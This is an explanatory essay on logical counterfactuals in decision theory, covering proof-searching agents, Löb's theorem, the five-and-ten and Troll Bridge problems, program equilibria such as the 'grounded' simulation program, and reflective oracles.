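The "if … then" of formal logic doesn't help, because it counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. "If `agent()` returns 'two boxes', then `world()` returns $5" is true in this sense. Mathematicians seem to use a stricter sense of "implies". Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) gives the example that they believed the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true. Nobody treats this like "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem", although both implications are valid.

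Suppositions that logic rules out are called counterpossibles or logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that agents embedded in their environment need a theory of counterpossibles. The paper's two attempts at such a theory use graphs and proof search.

### Changing a node in a graph

TDT and FDT rely on a graph with a node for the agent's output. Setting that node to a different value causes no contradiction, because it cuts the node off from whatever made the algorithm return its actual output.

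Soares and Fallenstein find that this fails when the agent has to draw the graph itself. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or deliberately obscured it. Finding exact copies of its algorithm would not be enough. For example, the agent might play a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate.

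The graph gives these numbers only if it has two arrows into the opponent's move, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a source of randomness. These arrows are easy to draw here because the description of the opponent mentions the agent, but they are much harder to draw if the opponent acts on its own imperfect model of the agent.

### A digit of pi that seems to depend on the choice

Drescher's objection concerns which other computations should change along with the agent's. He had asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that one depends on the other if, given what we already know, supposing an output for one lets us infer something new about the output of the other.

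Drescher tests this on a variant of the transparent-box problem. The predictor works out two things:

- D is true if the agent would take only box B on seeing the million.
- E is true if a certain digit of pi is zero. The predictor picks the digit's position at random, so far along that the agent can do no better than give E a probability of 10%.

The predictor puts the million in box B if exactly one of D and E is true.

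Suppose the agent sees the million. It can infer that if it takes one box, D is true, so E is false and the digit is not zero. If it takes both, D is false, so E is true and the digit is zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit of pi therefore depends on the agent's choice, even though nobody can choose a digit of pi. An agent that badly wants the digit to be zero, perhaps because someone will pay it a billion dollars if it is, will take both boxes.

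The mistake shows up if we compare policies from before the agent sees anything. Assume that it takes both boxes whenever it finds box B empty. Leaving out the billion, the two policies are worth

$$\text{one box: } 0.9\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.1\times 1{,}000=900{,}100,$$

$$\text{two boxes: } 0.1\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.9\times 1{,}000=101{,}000.$$

The digit is zero 10% of the time under either policy, so the billion adds $100 million to the expected payoff of each and should not affect the choice.

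Yudkowsky accepted that this part of TDT was unfinished and suggested two repairs. One was to build a complete graph of which mathematical facts make which others true. The other, which he preferred, was to distinguish what the agent learns by reasoning from what it learns by looking. The agent knows only from seeing the money that exactly one of D and E is true. The graph should therefore have arrows from D and from E to the contents of the box, so that changing D would change the contents but not E.

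He noticed that the same rule also handles a case in which an honest predictor tells you that you and Agent X will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma, but Agent X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The predictor found the match by working out each move separately, so your choice has no influence on the paper's move, and you should defect. If you had instead examined two programs and proved that they return the same thing, without yet knowing what, there would be a real link between their outputs.

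Drescher doubted that one can separate reasoning from looking. When a computer proves a theorem and prints the result, you learn a mathematical fact by reading a screen. If the rule forbids using such facts, a TDT agent loses some that it needs. If the rule allows them, the predictor could simulate the universe, prove as a theorem that the box will be full, and tell the agent. The agent could then make the same mistake about pi without opening its eyes. Yudkowsky said that his rule looked a bit ad hoc.

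### An agent that searches for proofs

Drescher also asked why anyone with a method for handling mathematical suppositions would use it only to draw arrows in a diagram. One could use it to work out directly whether returning "one box" leads to a million dollars. UDT works roughly this way, and proof search is an attempt to make the idea exact.

The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can prove statements about what programs return, and about what PA itself can prove. In the listing's terms, the agent of Soares and Fallenstein is:

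```
def agent():
    for payoff in payoffs:                # from best to worst
        for action in actions:
            if provable("if agent() = {action}, then world() = {payoff}"):
                return action
    return actions[0]
```

The function `provable` has to check whether a proof of any length exists, so it needs the imaginary halting device from Slepnev's 2011 model. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to write a program that someone could run.

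In Newcomb's problem, the agent first looks for a proof that either action yields $1,001,000 and finds none. It then tries $1,000,000. If `agent()` returns "one box", then both lines that call it receive "one box", so `world()` returns $1,000,000. This proof is short, so the agent finds it and takes one box.

The agent doesn't need to be told that the predictor runs a copy of it. This is also true when the predictor is a blackmailer who has stolen the agent's source code and will blackmail it only after predicting that it would pay. The agent's payoff, in millions of dollars, is 0 if there is no blackmail, −100 if it pays, and −150 if it refuses and suffers the damage. The agent can prove that refusing yields 0, because the blackmailer's copy of it would also refuse and the blackmail would never happen, so it refuses.

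The method fails when no action has a provable payoff. This can happen if the world contains chance events, or if other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

The method also fails when the program it examines is very simple. Suppose the choices are High, Medium and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and we ask what would be best for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Medium, so it also proves "if the program returns Medium, the payoff is 3". A search that tries Medium before High will recommend Medium. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a program should have done, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

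An agent that examines itself can run into a similar problem, even if it is much more complicated than this. The explanation uses a theorem about what PA can prove about its own proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Write $\Box P$ for "PA proves $P$". The logician Martin Löb showed in the 1950s that

$$\text{if PA proves } \Box P\rightarrow P,\ \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$", written $\Box P\rightarrow P$, only for statements $P$ that it can prove anyway, even though the conditional means only that PA's proofs of $P$ are reliable. Let $P$ be "0 = 1". Then $\Box P\rightarrow P$ means that PA is consistent, i.e. that it proves no contradiction. If PA proved this, it would also prove that 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

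The proof uses the same trick as quining. There is a sentence $L$ that means "if $L$ is provable, then $P$". Assume that PA proves $\Box P\rightarrow P$.

1. Suppose $L$ is provable. Then PA proves "if $L$ is provable, then $P$", because that is what $L$ says.
2. PA can check the proof of $L$, so it also proves "$L$ is provable".
3. From these two statements, PA proves $P$.
4. PA can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if $L$ is provable, then $P$ is provable".
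5. By assumption, PA proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$". So it proves "if $L$ is provable, then $P$".
6. That statement is $L$. So $L$ is provable, PA can check this, and PA proves $P$.

### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) applies the theorem to an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible.

```
def world():
    return agent()

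def agent():
    for proof in all_proofs_up_to(limit):
        if proof shows "(agent() = 5 -> world() = x) and
                        (agent() = 10 -> world() = y)" with x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

Here `x` and `y` can be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the $5 if it proves that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. It might find such a proof, though it seems obvious that it won't. Let S be the statement "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0".

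1. Suppose S has a proof within the agent's limit.
2. The agent finds it, or finds another proof that favours the $5 before it gets there. Either way it returns 5.
3. `world()` then returns 5, so "taking 5 yields 5" is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so "taking 10 yields 0" is also true, because its "if" part is false.
5. So S is true.
6. PA can follow steps 1 to 5, so it proves "if S is provable, then S".
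7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, whereas this agent stops at a limit. Logicians have a version for proofs of bounded length, and the argument goes through if the limit is high enough.)

This is a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it yields nothing, but that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. PA has not proved anything false, so the agent will not find a mistake by thinking longer.

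Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example by making $10 the default and $5 the response to a proof. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof of what both actions yield, then take the action that pays more. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, since the genuine proof is very short. But if we replace `world()` with a convoluted program that provably returns the same thing, the genuine proof has to work through the convoluted code. The spurious proof hardly gets longer, because it goes through the agent's code instead, so the agent may find it first.

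People rarely have this trouble. If you know that you will take the $10, you may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, and perhaps conclude that you would have to be blind to do that, but you still take the $10. The formal agent's absurd supposition is about the better option, which keeps the agent from choosing it.

### Making the agent unsure of its choice

No real agent is certain of its own behaviour, since its hardware might fail, but Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this does not help much. First, an agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the same proof for the case in which it does. Second, hardware failures are the wrong thing to imagine when considering another action. Suppose an agent would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to come with the other effects of that damage, so it keeps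 going left even if the right-hand path is better.

One could instead make the agent occasionally choose an action at random, so that it learns from experience what each action does. This works in many cases if the agent cannot predict when it is about to experiment, but it can mislead the agent when someone else is predicting its behaviour. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. An occasional random theft might go well for the agent, because the interviewer could not foresee it or would forgive it as a one-off. The agent would then learn only what happens when it steals unpredictably, and not that the interviewer would reject it if it stole as a matter of course.

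### Taking any action it proves it will not take

The usual repair for proof-searching agents is a rule known as playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately:

```
for action in actions:
    if provable("agent() != {action}"):
        return action
```

If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So as long as PA proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent never acts on the rule.

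This blocks the argument for S at step 2. PA easily proves that taking the $10 yields 10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the chicken rule would then make the agent take it. So S no longer follows from its own provability, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

The best-first search of Soares and Fallenstein follows much the same rule implicitly. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that if the agent takes this action, it gets the best payoff, since the "if" part would be false. The agent would find this proof in its first pass and take either that action or another one with the same guarantee. Because PA proves only truths, the action the agent takes yields the payoff proved for it. This is why the agent finds no proof for $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem. *UDT with known search order*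 (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that for agents with a simple search order that they know, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour.

The rule has drawbacks. An agent that has to rule out proofs of every length needs the halting device again. It also can never prove beforehand what it will do, even when this is obvious to everyone else.

The chicken rule also has a less visible drawback, which is that it makes the agent's suppositions strange. An agent with the rule takes the $10, and PA can verify that it would take the $5 only if the rule forced it to, which would require PA to have proved that the agent does not take the $5. PA would then prove both that the agent takes the $5 and that it doesn't. So when the agent supposes that it takes the $5, it is supposing that PA is inconsistent. This does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, because the agent still correctly concludes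 that it would get $5.

### Optimality results and their conditions

Provability logic is a cleaner setting for studying how well these agents do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, it is used to study what theories of arithmetic can express about what they can prove. It treats $\Box$ as an operator, like "and" or "not", and Löb's theorem is one of its principles. A mechanical procedure can decide which of its formulas are theorems, so one can often work out what an idealised agent does without a halting device.

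In this setting an agent and its problem are both formulas. A problem is *extensional* if what an agent receives depends only on which action it takes. This definition makes the idea of a fair problem precise, but no single agent does best on all extensional problems. For any agent X, one can construct a hostile extensional problem that rewards only actions other than the one X takes, much like the punishing copy in Yudkowsky and Soares's footnote.

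*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives two positive theorems about modal UDT, the version of the proof-searching agent written in provability logic. The earlier theorem is that for each decision problem of this kind there is some extra axiom that makes modal UDT perform optimally. The improved version compares it with a rival decision theory. Modal UDT does at least as well as the rival under two conditions:

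- The problem is extensional, and one can prove that it is.
- Modal UDT's proof system is strong enough to prove which action the rival takes and what it gets.

The extra axioms can all be consistency statements. One adds "PA is consistent", then "PA with that axiom is consistent", and so on, until the system is strong enough to settle the problem.

These theorems are compatible with the hostile problem because they show only that, for each problem they cover, some version of modal UDT is strong enough. Once the agent is fixed, someone can still construct a problem that defeats it. A stronger version could prove what X does and take the other action, but it would have a hostile problem of its own. The theorems do not cover problems that reward an agent for how it reaches its decision.

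### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which presents results due to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem where, unlike in the five-and-ten problem, it matters that the agent associates an unchosen action with inconsistent arithmetic. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through the stream instead. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason. In the simplest version, the troll does this exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up is worth −10.

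The agent takes the action with the highest payoff that it can prove. Let Q be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves Q, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields something better than −10.
3. So PA has proved two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can check the proof that made it cross, so it also proves that it does.
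4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if Q is provable, Q is true. PA can follow this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

The agent also proves that staying off the bridge yields 0, so it stays off.

It is reasonable for this agent not to cross, because it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that PA is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would have blown up is odd. Almost everyone believes that PA is consistent, and if it is, the bridge is safe. The agent reasons as though crossing would make PA inconsistent.

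Demski compares the proof-searching agent with an EDT agent in cases like the chewing-gum problem. The EDT agent avoids gum because chewing would be a sign of the gene, and the proof-searching agent avoids the bridge because crossing would be a sign that its logic is broken. Both agents add the action to what they know, as though they had observed it, and then work out what follows.

A reader's comment under the post defends the agent by arguing that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replies that in chess, you can't call a move insane until you have worked out what it leads to. If you assume that only an insane player would make the move, and that such a player will go on to lose, you might reject a winning move merely because you weren't going to make it. This seems right, because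 the comment explains how the agent reaches its conclusion, but crossing would still have been safe.

### Replacing proofs with probabilities

An agent that weighs risks should do better, because it could decide that PA is probably consistent and cross. Demski considers such an agent, which gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes and 1 to anything PA proves. It follows a probabilistic chicken rule, which makes it take any action it gives probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays put if the payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

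The argument hardly changes. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent then expects less from crossing than from staying, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove it, and the agent is certain that crossing yields −10.

This time the agent is making a mistake. Suppose the explosion is worth −0.000001 instead of −10, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its logic is faulty. If it weighed the risks, it would value crossing at about 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. But the proof still works with the smaller number, so the agent expects to lose 0.000001 by crossing and stays where it is without weighing the risks.

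Random experimenting doesn't get the agent across safely either, if the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb reason. If PA proves that crossing yields −10, an agent that plays repeatedly crosses only when it is experimenting or when the chicken rule applies, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. By Löb's theorem, it again follows that PA does prove that crossing yields −10.

All these agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Logical induction, which Demski cited in reply to Schwarz, drops this assumption. It gives mathematical statements probabilities that change as more proofs are found, and these probabilities can be treated as prices for bets on the statements. No practical betting strategy must be able to make unlimited money from these prices while risking only a limited loss. Ordinary programs can meet this requirement, although the known methods are far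 too slow to use.

Demski claims that an agent that uses logical induction and experiments at random still ends up refusing to cross. Facing one troll bridge after another, it might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and stop despite its experience. He omits the proof of this claim, and the missing steps are not trivial. Löb's theorem applies to what PA can prove at all, whereas this agent acts on what it has worked out so far. The version of the theorem for bounded proofs may close the gap, but someone would have to show that it fits how the agent's probabilities change.

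An agent that learns only from its payoffs and does no logical reasoning is not vulnerable to the proof. It might never learn to cross if the troll punishes every experiment. But if it starts out optimistic enough about the bridge, it crosses, gets a good payoff, and keeps crossing.

Dropping the chicken rule would be a rash response, because spurious proofs would return, and they are far more common than trolls. Some other account of logical counterfactuals might avoid both problems. One proposal is based on the length of the proof needed to get from a supposed action to each outcome, but Troll Bridge was originally a counterexample to it. Demski also allows that the problem may be too hard, and that any agent that reasons logically about itself will be open to arguments of this kind.

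## Programs that run each other

An agent that can read the predictor's program could try a more direct method than proofs or probabilities, and simply run that program to see the forecast. This fails if the predictor also works by running the agent:

```
def agent():
    forecast = predictor()
    return best_reply(forecast)

def predictor():
    return agent()
```

Here `best_reply` stands for whatever the agent does with the forecast. Neither program ever finishes. Suppose `agent()` finished after $n$ steps. Those steps would include a complete run of `predictor()`, which would include another complete run of `agent()` that took fewer than $n$ steps. But a program with no input and no randomness takes the same number of steps every time, so this is impossible.

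The agent never reaches the line with `best_reply`, so the result would be the same even if `best_reply` ignored the forecast and always returned "one box". A faster computer would only run out of memory sooner, because each unfinished call takes up space.

### An agent that does the opposite

A cleverer predictor might find a shortcut that avoids the loop. Suppose that `predict` takes the text of any agent's program and always returns a forecast, by whatever method. An agent can obtain its own text by quining, and then do this:

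```
def opposite():
    if predict(text(opposite)) == "one box":
        return "two boxes"
    return "one box"
```

If `predict` returns "one box", the agent takes both boxes, and if it returns "two boxes", the agent takes one, so the forecast is wrong either way. This is a diagonal argument, with the same form as the proof that no program solves the halting problem.

The argument shows that no program can always return a forecast and be right about every agent. A different predictor could still forecast `opposite` correctly by running it, since `opposite` finishes soon after `predict` does. But that predictor would be wrong about its own version of `opposite`.

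A predictor can still be right about every agent that doesn't run it or lacks the time to finish running it. It can also be right 99% of the time, which is accurate enough for Newcomb's problem, if few of the agents it meets run it and do the opposite of what it predicts. An agent can't reliably do the opposite if the predictor's code is secret or its forecast depends on a coin toss that the agent can't see.

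The economist Ken Binmore discussed this difficulty in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) quote in *Reflective Oracles*. If players are machines, he suggested, they could begin a game by exchanging numbers that encode every detail of their design. A perfectly rational machine should then be able to predict its opponent, and a machine that can run any program can do this. But in Binmore's view, it cannot predict its opponents perfectly while also playing the game itself. He considered perfect rationality unattainable in this sense.

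Some programs can predict each other and play, such as two programs that always defect. The difficulty is greatest in games that reward a player for being contrary, such as matching pennies. Each of two players chooses heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs that predict each other correctly and choose the winning response. If the first chooses heads, the second chooses tails. But the first would have predicted tails and chosen tails too. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction.

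The imaginary halting device from earlier sections does not help here. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a machine with such a device can predict ordinary programs, but in general it cannot predict another machine that has one.

### Program games and the identical-text program

A program game is a game in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and returns a move. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* to test programs written by language models:

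| A player's move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

An obvious program to submit is one that runs the opponent's program and copies its move. If the other player submits it too, they loop forever. The simplest escape is to compare texts without running anything:

```
def clique(opponent):
    if text(opponent) == text(clique):
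        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

If both players submit `clique`, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's `clique` defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The two `clique` programs therefore form a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, but the program is older. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) with discovering it, and Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz with rediscovering it.

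The players don't need FDT to cooperate in this way. A causal decision theorist would also submit `clique` if she expected her opponent to, because her opponent's program would read hers and cooperate as a result. `clique` itself doesn't calculate expected payoffs.

A single extra space can prevent cooperation. If one player types `return  "defect"` with two spaces, each program detects that the other's text differs from its own, so both defect and each player gets 1, even though the programs would behave identically against anyone else. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld adds that a player might write "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate", which would also make both programs defect. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but people who write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, would be very unlikely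 to produce the same one.

Looser comparisons of text can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls a tournament, held around 2014, in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

Programs that compare texts can also sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that they can reach any payoffs the players could get by choosing their moves independently, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them to. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, and the second gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. Neither can do better by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then defect and leave them with at most 1.

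Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that any equilibrium of the original game that involves no randomising is still an equilibrium when players submit programs. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, but the players still need a way to settle on the same equilibrium.

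### Simulation with a random stop

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the idea of running the opponent and found a simple way to stop the loop. The program cooperates outright with some small probability $e$, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its move:

```
def grounded(opponent):
    if random() < e:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(grounded)
```

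Suppose both players submit `grounded`. The first player's program usually runs the second's, which usually runs the first's again, and so on. Each run has a chance $e$ of being the last. The probability that the chain goes beyond $n$ runs is therefore $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average chain is $1/e$ runs long, counting the first, or 100 runs if $e$ is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate every time.

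Against a program that always defects, `grounded` cooperates only with probability $e$. The defector earns

$$5e+1(1-e)=1+4e,$$

which is less than 3 when $e$ is under one half.

With these payoffs, however, a program that defects only occasionally can do better than one that always defects. Suppose a program cooperates with probability $c$ each time someone runs it against `grounded`. Then `grounded` cooperates with probability $e+(1-e)c$, and the other player earns

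$$1+4e+(3-5e)c-(1-e)c^2.$$

This equals 3 when $c$ is 1. If $e$ is 0.4, constant defection earns only 2.6, but defecting 20% of the time earns 3.016. Two copies of `grounded` are in equilibrium only if $e$ is at most one third, a stricter condition that also makes occasional defection unprofitable.

The bound is different in Oesterheld's 2022 paper because he uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With those payoffs, defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does, and any $e$ up to two thirds works. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so a player can gain by defecting occasionally, as long as the other player still mostly cooperates.

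Making $e$ very small increases the number of runs needed. At $e$ = 0.001, a constant defector earns only 1.004, but two copies of `grounded` need 1,000 runs on average to reach a conclusion that was obvious from the start, which Filan finds wasteful. Oesterheld replies that a program could recognise such an opponent from its code and determine, without running it, that the answer is "cooperate" however long the chain is.

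An extra space or a different value of $e$ doesn't matter to `grounded`, because it responds only to what the opponent does. It also doesn't have to analyse the opponent's code, which might be a large neural network that nobody can prove anything useful about. Oesterheld's 2022 paper shows that `grounded` also cooperates with several programs that search for proofs about their opponents.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. In `grounded`, the random stop corresponds to the first round, and the simulation corresponds to the opponent's last move. Oesterheld shows that one can convert other strategies for repeated games in the same way, as long as they depend only on the opponent's last move.

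One drawback of `grounded` is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when defecting would get it 5. Filan thinks this is sad, but Oesterheld is less sure, because the right choice depends on who wrote the opponent. If the opponent is just a rock with "cooperate" written on it, one should defect. But a strategic player might choose at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on up the list. Anyone facing this player should cooperate even with the unconditional cooperator, because another program on the list may be simulating that encounter to see what they do.

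### More samples and more players

Running the opponent once is not always enough. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a trust game in which player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything.

Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 is fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability $q$, player 1 sends with probability $1-q$, and player 2 expects

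$$(1-q)(2+4q)=2+2q-4q^2.$$

At $q$ = 0.25 this is $2.25, more than the $2 from always being fair. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends only if both are fair, player 2 expects $(1-q)^2(2+4q)$, which is about $1.69 at $q$ = 0.25 and never exceeds $2. A program that is always fair is then a best response for player 2, and the two programs form an equilibrium.

Player 1 can safely run player 2 twice because player 2 runs nobody. But when every program runs two others, the simulations can multiply faster than they stop. In a game with three players, suppose that each program stops with probability $e$ and otherwise runs both of the others. On average, one run leads directly to $2(1-e)$ more, which is above 1 when $e$ is under one half. The probability $f$ that the whole process ever finishes satisfies

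$$f=e+(1-e)f^2,$$

because either the first program stops at once or both of its simulations have to finish. For $e$ below one half, the solution that applies is $f=e/(1-e)$. At $e$ = 0.1, the programs finish only about 11% of the time.

A program could run just one other player, chosen at random. This works in a prisoner's dilemma with three players, where a program that finds a defector can punish everyone by defecting. It fails in games where a player has to punish the right player. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may only have been punishing player 3.

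Cooper and colleagues ensure that these programs halt by fixing the depth of simulation in advance. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below $e$. If $e$ is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, the count is 2. The program then runs all the players' programs with the first number removed, which gives them a count of 1, and again with the first two removed, which gives them a count of 0. A program with a count of 0 chooses its move without running any others. Every simulated program has a lower count than the one that runs it, so the process must end.

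The programs now behave like players in a repeated game who can look back at every earlier round, not just the last. This method repeats the same simulations so often that its average running time is infinite, but storing and reusing the results makes it finite.

How much the programs can achieve depends on whether they all read the same random numbers. If they do, they can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as each player gets strictly more than the minimum the others could force on them. Tennenholtz obtained essentially the same range of payoffs with programs that compare each other's text, but these programs don't depend on the exact wording of the code.

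If each program has its own random numbers, some of those equilibria disappear. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. If pirate 1 defects, he gets 14 unless both others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose he defects only when his count is high. The others can detect this only when their own counts are higher, and since their random numbers are separate from his, they often miss it. He gains 4 if he gets away with defecting and loses only 1 if he is punished, so the others would have to catch him most of the time to deter him.

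Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that work only by running each other cannot keep all three pirates cooperating. They assume that programs don't punish anyone by deliberately running forever. The full result still holds in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's move. Nobody has worked out exactly which equilibria are possible in other games.

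### Reflective oracles

`grounded` avoids endless simulation by sometimes acting without simulating its opponent. Fallenstein and colleagues instead use an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which lets players know each other's odds exactly without requiring that a program compute them.

Given a machine $M$ and a number $p$, the device answers yes or no to whether $M$'s probability of returning 1 is above $p$. The machine may toss coins, and it may itself consult the same oracle. For machines that finish with probability 1 and return 0 or 1, the rules are:

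- If the probability is above $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below $p$, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The freedom to randomise at the threshold is what makes consistent answers possible. Consider a machine that asks about itself and does the opposite:

```
def liar():
    if oracle("is P(liar() = 1) greater than 1/2?"):
        return 0
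    return 1
```

If the oracle always answered yes, `liar` would always return 0, so the correct answer would be no. Always answering no fails too, because `liar` would then always return 1 and the correct answer would be yes. The oracle can only be consistent by answering yes exactly half the time. `liar` then returns 1 with probability one half, which is the threshold at which the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

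This doesn't contradict the argument about `opposite`, because the oracle gives only the odds of each number `liar` might return, not the number it will return on a given run. It is harder to show that one set of answers can be consistent for every machine at once, including machines that query the oracle about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this using a fixed-point theorem, the kind of result that also guarantees that games have equilibria.

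Matching pennies now has a solution. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the probabilities that the two players choose heads. The first player wins with probability $h_2$ by choosing heads and $1-h_2$ by choosing tails, so heads is better when $h_2$ is above one half. The second player wins by mismatching, so should prefer heads when $1-h_1$ is above one half. Each player asks the oracle whether the probability of winning with heads is above one half, and chooses heads if the answer is yes.

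1. Suppose $h_2$ is above one half. The first player always chooses heads, so the second always chooses tails, and $h_2$ is 0. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose $h_2$ is below one half. The first player always chooses tails, so the second always chooses heads, and $h_2$ is 1. This is also a contradiction.
3. So $h_2$ is exactly one half, which means that the second player is not following a definite answer. This happens only if $h_1$ is one half too.

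Both players therefore choose heads half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle, since neither player's program tosses a coin. More generally, players who use the oracle to maximise their expected payoffs always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is also a reflective oracle that leads the players to it.

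These players use CDT, so they defect in the prisoner's dilemma even against copies of themselves, although each knows exactly how likely the other is to cooperate. Predicting each other accurately is not enough to make copies cooperate. Each also needs either a reason to treat the other's move as depending on its own, or a program that rewards cooperation.

NicerBot is one attempt to build such a program for players with an oracle. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes it as cooperating with a probability slightly higher than the one predicted for its opponent. When two NicerBots play, each cooperates slightly more than the other is predicted to, so both end up cooperating all the time. But the essay notes that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. If NicerBot adds $e$ to its opponent's probability, an opponent that cooperates with probability $1-e$ still gets full cooperation.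 With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that opponent earns $3+2e$ on average, instead of the 3 it would earn by always cooperating.

Another diagonal argument shows that no program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities. If a program could calculate, to any desired accuracy, the probability that the oracle answers yes to a given question, one could build a version of `liar` that calculates this probability instead of consulting the oracle. It returns 0 if the calculated probability is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. This machine doesn't randomise. If it returns 0, the oracle must always answer no, so the calculated probability should have been close to 0 and the machine should have returned 1. If it returns 1, the oracle must always answer yes, so the machine should have returned 0.

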